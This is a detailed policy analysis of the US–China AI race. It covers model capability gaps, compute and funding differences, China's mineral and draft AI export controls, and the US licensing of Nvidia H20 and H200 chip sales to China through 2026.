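The gap between Chinese and American models also varies widely by task, which a single number cannot show. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 came first in a vote on web-page design, ahead of every American model, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly below the frontier in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind on similar tasks.

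Private tests are the best evidence because nobody can prepare for them. They suggest that Chinese models are at least six months behind in general ability, though much closer in popular uses such as web design. Estimates from wider sets of tests are mostly compatible with this. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, according to NDTV. Studies of open-weight models leave out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which is closed, but Tom's Hardware reports that users have been less enthusiastic about it than about earlier Qwen models.

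It is even less clear whether the gap has been shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to about three by June 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The blogger thezvi also points out in *On Kimi K3* that a month's lag is a larger difference in ability when models improve faster, so the difference can grow even if the lag stays constant.

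### Compute, money and staff

American labs have generally used much more computation for their leading models. The table shows some of Epoch AI's estimates, with scores on its index of overall capability:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
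| Qwen3-235B | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months later, with less than a tenth of the computation. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Developers also learn from each other's published methods, so reaching a given level later takes less computation.

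The final run is also a shrinking part of the work. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training, in which developers refine a model after it has learned from text, will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. DeepSeek used only 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours for post-training, so V3's budget is a poor guide to what competing at the frontier costs now.

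The gap in total computing power between the United States and China is larger than many benchmark results suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips, including smuggled and rented ones. That is a fifth of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026.

American companies also have more money. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026). The index lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working at American institutions in 2025.

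### Serving users and changing chips

Chip shortages affect more than training. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that a small lab can train a leading model with less computation and still be too poor to offer it to users, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Somaia works for a competitor, but Premier Li Qiang and the Chinese practitioners whom Graylin and colleagues heard have described similar constraints. More recently, Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

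Serving a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive. Its parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them would take 20 H800s. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software foundation Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more AI chips for running it. Many users can share such a system, which lowers the cost of each answer, but a company must obtain all the chips before it can serve anyone.

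K3 also tends to generate many tokens before it answers. It costs an average of $0.94 a task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. The saving over GPT-5.6 Sol is much smaller than Chinese models are reputed to offer, which suggests that a low price per token does not always mean low demand for chips.

Open weights let developers pass some of this burden to others. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200, a chip too powerful to qualify for the American exception that lets China buy the H200. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, suspects that Chinese companies release their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves, The Decoder reports. If he is right, the controls have helped Chinese models spread abroad. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were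 Chinese open-weight models in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025, so heavy use may not earn Chinese labs much money for chips.

To use domestic chips, DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Some of V3's efficiency came from code written specifically for Nvidia's links between chips, and engineers have to redo that kind of work for Huawei's. Huawei's chips are also slower. The Ascend 950DT reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, about a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's Rubin, so DeepSeek would need many more chips even if it translated its software perfectly.

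### What researchers have measured

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of the controls' effect on Chinese developers. It measures how often programmers copied, or "forked", language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 for each project associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for each American project. The difference was largest around the controls that directly restricted computing power.

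Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards subjects that help when chips are scarce, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

The comparison with American projects accounts for worldwide enthusiasm for AI, but not for changes specific to China. The Chinese government had encouraged open collaboration since 2015 and later made open source a national strategy, and Chinese developers had their own reasons to build on DeepSeek's models. The study therefore shows an association but does not prove causation. It also counts forks, which are copies of a project's code, and these are a better measure of interest in a project than of invention.

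Opponents of the controls have long warned that they would reduce American chip companies' revenue and therefore their research. The controls have reduced revenue. Jin and colleagues mention a multibillion-dollar charge that Nvidia took on unsold H20s after the government began requiring licences for them. There is less sign that Nvidia's research has suffered. The company was worth $4.5 trillion in early 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues note, and its chips' speed kept growing rapidly through 2025. The AI boom outside China could be hiding some harm, though, and companies with fewer other customers may suffer more than Nvidia has.

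### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more inventive?

Somaia thinks scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on, and gives the example of Mooncake, software that Moonshot built because it did not have enough chips. The way DeepSeek divided up V3's training is a similar example. Together with the shift in research subjects, these examples make a reasonable case for Somaia's view.

It is much harder to show that scarcity made Chinese labs more inventive overall. DeepSeek had already used compressed memory and its own mixture-of-experts design in V2, and Google researchers had published an earlier mixture-of-experts design, GShard, by 2021. American labs also value efficiency, because they can use whatever they save to build a larger model. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, trained gpt-oss-120b with about the same computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B scored about five points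 higher, but the margins of error overlap, and one pair of models is weak evidence that Chinese labs are more efficient in general.

Scarcity also prevents some inventions. According to Qian, researchers at Chinese labs have less freedom to try new ideas because they lack compute, which makes it harder to recruit people from the United States. Nobody can count the experiments that labs never ran, so stories about successful workarounds will tend to make scarcity look more productive than it was.

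Efficiency alone does not close the gap between Chinese and American labs, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs can use them too. If two labs both adopt a method that halves the computation needed for a given result, the lab with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power.

### Would the gap be smaller without the controls?

More chips would probably help Chinese labs. They have the demand and the engineers to use them, and the limits on what they can buy affect training, experiments and service to customers. thezvi judges Kimi K3 to be further behind in pre-training than in post-training, as one would expect from a lab with talented staff and too few chips.

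The size of the effect is unknown, partly because there is no good record of how far Chinese models trailed American ones before the controls. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Those figures start after the first chip rule, so they cannot show whether the rule made the lag longer.

Less money and lower pay would hold Chinese labs back even if they could buy any chip. Stockpiled chips, chips rented abroad and the slow tightening of the rules have kept them closer to the frontier than strict controls would have allowed. Distillation may also have helped, although according to The Decoder, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that it did not seem enough to explain K3's results. The controls could therefore greatly reduce the supply of chips and still appear to have only a small effect on the models.

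Companies with plenty of chips can also lag behind the frontier. Amazon is among the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet by Raschka's measure its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. Some of China's lag would probably remain even if the United States lifted every restriction.

The coming year may give clearer evidence, since the United States has tightened its rules on rented chips. But American labs strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so if all Chinese labs fall further behind, either change could be the cause. Comparing labs would be more useful, because if those that relied most on rented chips fall furthest behind, a chip shortage is the more likely explanation.

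## China's export controls on minerals and AI technology

China built its own export controls while its diplomats were asking for trade in technology without discrimination. It began in 2023 with two metals used in chips, and by October 2026 it was proposing to restrict exports of its best AI models. The mineral controls gave Beijing bargaining power, and in 2025 it paused some of them in exchange for the United States pausing one of its rules.

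### From gallium to rare earths

China's export controls are based on a 2020 law. China added detailed regulations and a single list of dual-use goods in December 2024, according to Han Kun (2025), a Chinese law firm. The Commerce Ministry had started its mineral controls with gallium, used in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium, used in infrared optics and optical fibre. Exporters have needed a licence for gallium since August 2023. Gallium's price then rose sharply and buyers looked for other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

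On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, the ministry issued a notice that applied only to the United States. The first clause banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, the ministry would "in principle" refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would examine buyers of graphite more strictly. Refusing licences "in principle" works much like the American presumption of denial. Since the first clause already covered the military, the second added only civilian buyers. China could argue that these buyers might pass the materials on to the military, which is the same argument the United States makes about Chinese buyers of chips.

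In February 2025 China began requiring licences to export tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. In April, as Trump raised tariffs, it added seven of the 17 rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and optics. On 9 October it announced controls on five more rare earths, along with processing equipment, battery technology and some industrial diamonds.

The October rules also borrowed American methods. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) explains that they would have required Beijing's permission for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual American threshold for controlled parts in foreign goods is 25 per cent. The rules also covered listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, just as the American foreign direct product rule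 covers chips made with American tools.

China also tried to control the means of producing rare earths elsewhere. The Commerce Ministry's Announcement 62 required licences for know-how in mining, separation, magnet-making and recycling, and for help with installing or repairing production lines. Chinese citizens and companies would have needed a licence even for uncontrolled goods and services if they knew these would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. American controls on chipmaking machines similarly make it harder for customers to replace their supplier.

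### Why rare earths gave China leverage

The US Geological Survey estimates that China's share of gallium production in 2025 was far larger than its share of antimony mining, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The rare-earth figures come from Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025).

| Material | What the share measures | China's share |
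|---|---|---|
| Gallium | production of primary low-purity metal | 99% |
| Natural graphite | output | about 80% |
| Antimony | mining | 36% |
| Rare earths | production | about 69% |
| Rare earths | processing capacity | about 85% |

For rare earths, processing matters more than mining. The elements are chemically so similar that separating them takes many repeated steps, and ore from another country is of little use until someone separates it. Manufacturers need only small amounts, but a carmaker cannot finish an electric motor without its rare-earth magnets, and many weapons need them too. China can therefore delay a large amount of foreign production while losing little export revenue.

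This leverage may fade sooner than America's hold over chipmaking. Other countries know how to separate rare earths and mainly need processing plants, whereas no company outside the Netherlands sells an EUV machine. But building plants takes years, and in 2025 the shortage was immediate. The Straits Times reports that China's controls helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

### What each side suspended

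Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. In the central exchange, the United States suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

The affiliates rule, issued on 29 September 2025, extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS (2025) counted indirect and combined holdings, so the rule would cover a supplier owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. The rule made it harder for listed companies to trade through unlisted subsidiaries, but it did not cover a business that a listed company had sold outright, as Huawei sold Honor, unless the new owners were also listed.

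China suspended the six October announcements until 10 November 2026, according to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025). The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start in December, so they never took effect. The Commerce Ministry's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) also suspended the second clause of its 2024 notice, on gallium and the other materials, until 27 November 2026. The ministry kept the ban on sales to the American military and the April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets.

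The American account of the deal, summarised by The National Law Review (2025), was that China would issue general licences for American users of these minerals and their suppliers, effectively removing controls dating from 2023. The Chinese notices, however, only suspended particular measures. On 6 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, complained to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that China had not fully kept its promises on rare earths. United Daily News cites a think tank's estimate that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after Busan. Stockpiling or trade through third countries could explain part of such a fall, but if licensing was the main cause, China can restrict supply severely without announcing a ban.

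China used its leverage to win the suspension of a new rule in the truce, but the main restrictions it objects to, including the American limits on chip performance, stayed in force.

US and Chinese export controls both affected Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power over the company's major decisions, saying it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. After the Busan meeting, China allowed some shipments to resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The dispute over control of the company continued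 in the Dutch courts.

### What happens on 10 January 2027

On 24 November 2026, China extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. The suspension had been due to expire in late November. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension did not end China's export-control system, because exporters still need ordinary licences.

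The rest of the truce expires earlier. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has paused its October 2025 controls until 10 January. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the American affiliates rule is suspended through the same day and will return automatically unless BIS acts. Without a further deal, exporters to China would again have to investigate who owns their customers, and China's claim to control foreign-made goods could take effect for the first time. The ban on gallium and the other materials could follow 17 days later.

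The two governments are negotiating an extension, and Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. But on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on rented chips.

Both sides have continued to add restrictions during the truce. China issued a regulation on supply-chain security in April 2026, and a Shenzhen government trade bulletin lists new procedures from June for the Commerce Ministry's supply-chain investigations. That month China also banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, according to China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In August it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States after American restrictions on Chinese equipment, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置*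 (2026).

### The draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November. China has kept the catalogue since 2001, and added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

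The draft would ban six AI technologies from export and require licences for 17. A large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

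The first test uses the same computation threshold as the US AI Diffusion Rule did. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computation. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already passed the size test.

The size test covers mixture-of-experts models, which take relatively little computation to train for their size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, it could train on about 175 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁶ operations, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Developers could avoid the size test by building a model just under 2 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit the American limits. The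 ranking test is harder to plan for because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

Separately, the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category of information. Models trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, would need a licence. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, this would apply even if the data never left China. The draft exempts important data that is legally public. It also exempts models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, if they meet conditions such as not reproducing it in answers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size test as applying to models trained on important data, but ChinaTalk and the law firm treat the size test and the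 training-data rules as separate.

Other proposed bans cover agents designed for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and AI that generates malicious code. Designs for AI chips made at 14 nanometres or below, or with advanced packaging, would need a licence.

The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches people abroad:

| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
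| Customers use it through an app, website or programming interface | no export licence |
| A lightweight version runs on a phone or computer | no export licence |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | ordinary licence |
| The company publishes the weights | automatic licence; no control once they are public |

Companies already have to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, transfer ownership abroad or come under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control requirement to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta in December 2025. The Chinese government reversed the deal through a security review. Under the new rules, it could require an export licence for such a sale, even if the company had moved abroad.

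### Whether China contradicts itself

Beijing responds that its controls are meant to limit misuse without blocking ordinary trade. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson warns that non-state actors or malicious organisations could use some of these technologies to attack critical systems. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and the draft does not target any country.

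This defence is reasonable for AI models. An American could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website or download its published weights, which fits China's claim that all countries have a right to use technology. The proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code also has a clear security purpose.

The ranking test is harder to defend on those grounds, because a model can be among the world's ten most efficient to train without being especially dangerous. In its published answers, the ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This resembles the old American "sliding scale", under which the limits changed as technology advanced. China might reply that restricting a technology is pointless once everyone has it, but the United States could say the same about older chips.

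The ministry also promises extra help with exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose reported founders include no major Western democracy. This would favour some buyers over others, though much less than the American chip rules do.

The 2024 minerals ban contradicts China's position more clearly. It singled out one country and restricted civilian buyers there, which China accuses the United States of doing with chips. China can call the ban retaliation, but the World Trade Organization requires members to obtain authorisation before retaliating, and China has not even requested a panel in its chip case.

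How China applies the AI controls will matter more than the wording of the draft. Within a week of the draft's publication, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. These cases are encouraging, but they tested only registration, and none of DeepSeek's models had reached 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. If it wants to publish the weights of one after the controls take effect, the ministry will have to decide whether to grant the automatic licence as a matter of course.

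## The sale of H20 and H200 chips to China

From the summer of 2025, the Trump administration was willing to sell China some of the AI chips that Chinese diplomats said their country had a right to buy. Chinese companies wanted many of them, but their government discouraged the purchases, and few arrived.

### The H20

In April 2025, BIS began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, and for AMD's similar MI308. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), officials told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last indefinitely.

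The requirement stayed, but the policy behind it changed within three months. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on a trip to China that Washington would let sales resume. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* reports that licences were slow to follow because BIS had lost staff and thousands of applications had stalled. In August Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that this gave the government an incentive to grant licences, Export Compliance Daily reports.

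On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "back doors", hidden functions that would let an outsider locate the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and the regulator published no evidence that it did. The suspicion had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location.

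In late August, Nvidia thought it might sell as much as $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if political tensions eased, according to Fortune (2025). VectorShift reports that it sold about $50 million worth, one per cent of that amount. The US government's 15 per cent share of those sales would be $7.5 million.

### The offer of the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The administration had restricted the H20 eight months earlier because it might go into a supercomputer, and the H200 is far better suited to building one. Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license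 reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology.

The rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's class that were already on sale in the United States. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the limit of 21,000.

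Sales of a product to China are capped at half of that product's American sales. The cap is looser than it sounds because the Bureau of Industry and Security counts American sales from the day the product first shipped, which for the H200 was in 2024. If American customers had bought a million H200s by the date of an application, 500,000 could go to China even if nobody in America still wanted one. But the cap is also stricter than it sounds, because China would get up to half as many H200s and none of the much faster chips that American companies have bought since.

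As part of the customer checks, the exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and give BIS a list of the companies in China and seven other places that will rent the chips remotely. Unless BIS agrees, a cloud company may not give a user not listed in the application the weights of a model trained on the chips. BIS says it will routinely check these certifications, but it has long had trouble finding out who uses chips once they are in China.

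Some of the buyers helped edit the conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that around early 2026 he received draft conditions from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Teter combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with US officials. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Brian Mast, opposes the sales.

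### How 25 per cent of the revenue became a tariff

American law forbids the government from charging fees for export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Rep. Amo's office said the planned 25 per cent share was probably illegal because of the ban on fees. On 14 January Trump instead proclaimed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests the tariff may be a way around that ban.

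The arrangement depends on the chips passing through the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, but the January rule covers only exports from the US and requires samples to be tested at a laboratory in the US before export. Chips bound for China therefore have to enter the US first, and the tariff applies on entry.

The tariff covers two ranges of chip (Mondaq, 2026). The first is chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. This includes the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but excludes the H100, which has the same TPP but slower memory. The second is a narrow range around the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research and start-ups are exempt, so the tariff applies mostly to chips for resale abroad.

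A tariff may solve the legal problem, but it does not address Amo's other objection, that the government earns more when it approves more chips.

### Approvals and deliveries

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Some of the delay arose in the US, where BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and Kessler insisted on personally examining almost every application, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*.

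By mid-May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, Quartz (2026) reports. A shortage of licensing staff cannot explain this delay after approval. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld report.

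Deliveries then picked up briefly. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, although it had assumed no such revenue in its forecast. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to Barkha Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

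Two days later Mast published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The records cover Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Vishal Mathur (2026) points out in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped", so neither company had delivered any of these chips yet.

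Nvidia has not said how many chips the later $2.4 billion paid for. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number approved, not counting any that AMD delivered.

| Buyer | Chips approved by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes a former official, Chris McGuire, who found it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30 per cent of the approvals. However, only Tencent, with 17 per cent of the chips, was on the list when BIS approved its orders. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, after the period the records cover, according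 to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). The list is also separate from the Entity List and does not itself bar a company from buying chips.

### Dependence against computing power

The main argument for selling the chips is that it keeps China dependent, because engineers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing programs for its CUDA software instead of improving Huawei's. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way.

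Supporters also want the revenue, which helps pay for research. Nvidia has estimated that the Chinese market is worth about $50 billion a year. But the company's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of that. Nvidia therefore has little need for Chinese sales to finance its next chip, at least while demand elsewhere stays strong.

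Trump's argument about demand for Chinese chips has a different weakness. Chinese companies are short of chips of every kind, so Huawei's output depends mainly on how much memory it can get. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. While the shortage lasts, Alibaba will probably buy H200s in addition to Huawei chips, not in place of them. H200 sales might still slow the conversion of Chinese software to Huawei's system, and over ten years that could matter more than this year's orders.

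Opponents object to the extra computing power. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Moolenaar (2025) warned Lutnick that China could get millions of chips that are generations ahead of its own. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have provided at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Epoch AI expects from all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. The military danger is hard to judge. The January rule excludes military users, and the Chinese army's known orders are tiny, so most of the benefit would have gone to companies whose models compete with American ones.

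Supporters of the sales cannot easily claim that the chips are both harmless and attractive, because a chip good enough to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei for long would also help them train strong models and catch up. When the administration describes the H200 as generations behind, it answers its critics but weakens its own argument that the sales keep China dependent on American chips.

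### Why Beijing held back

Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid relying on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Lutnick is not a neutral source, but the regulator's summons over the H20 and the reported order that new state-funded data centres use only domestic AI chips both fit his explanation. If he is right, China's leaders believe the American theory of dependence and have acted on it. That is a serious problem for the theory, because the sales need the consent of the government they are supposed to make dependent, and American officials had explained the plan in public.

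China's conduct doesn't fully support the opponents' case either. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, and Chinese buyers edited the licence conditions, so the demand was real. But if China's leaders had thought the H200 would transform their army, they would probably have let more of them in. The $2.4 billion of sales suggests that they rationed the chips but never banned them outright. They seem to have judged that the harm from Huawei losing orders would outweigh the benefit of the extra computing power. Or they may have been holding out for better chips, since Nvidia also sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips and Trump did not give it.

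By May 2026, Chinese companies held licences for hundreds of thousands of good chips that Beijing had told them not to collect. China cannot blame American controls for that part of its shortage, which is awkward for its claim to equal access. The episode does not refute the claim, though, because a right to buy chips does not oblige China to buy them. The offer was also for limited numbers of an older chip, and it required buyers to tell the US government who would use it.

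### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defence bill

Many members of Congress did not want to leave such sales to the president. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). The bill follows the procedure for large arms sales. The Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both chambers.

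The bill's ban on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, would therefore have more effect. The ban would last two years under the January version and at least 18 months under the latest one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as writing important security requirements from the January rule into law, which could allow H200 sales that meet them. Roll Call (2026) reports that a bill from Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have banned the H200 as well, but the committee had not taken it up by the January vote.

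A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, had failed a year earlier. It would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the House again passed a defence bill without comparable chip provisions in 2026, while the Senate's version contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. The administration gave lawmakers technical advice without endorsing the bills. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for export violations, strengthened the case for the bills in Congress.

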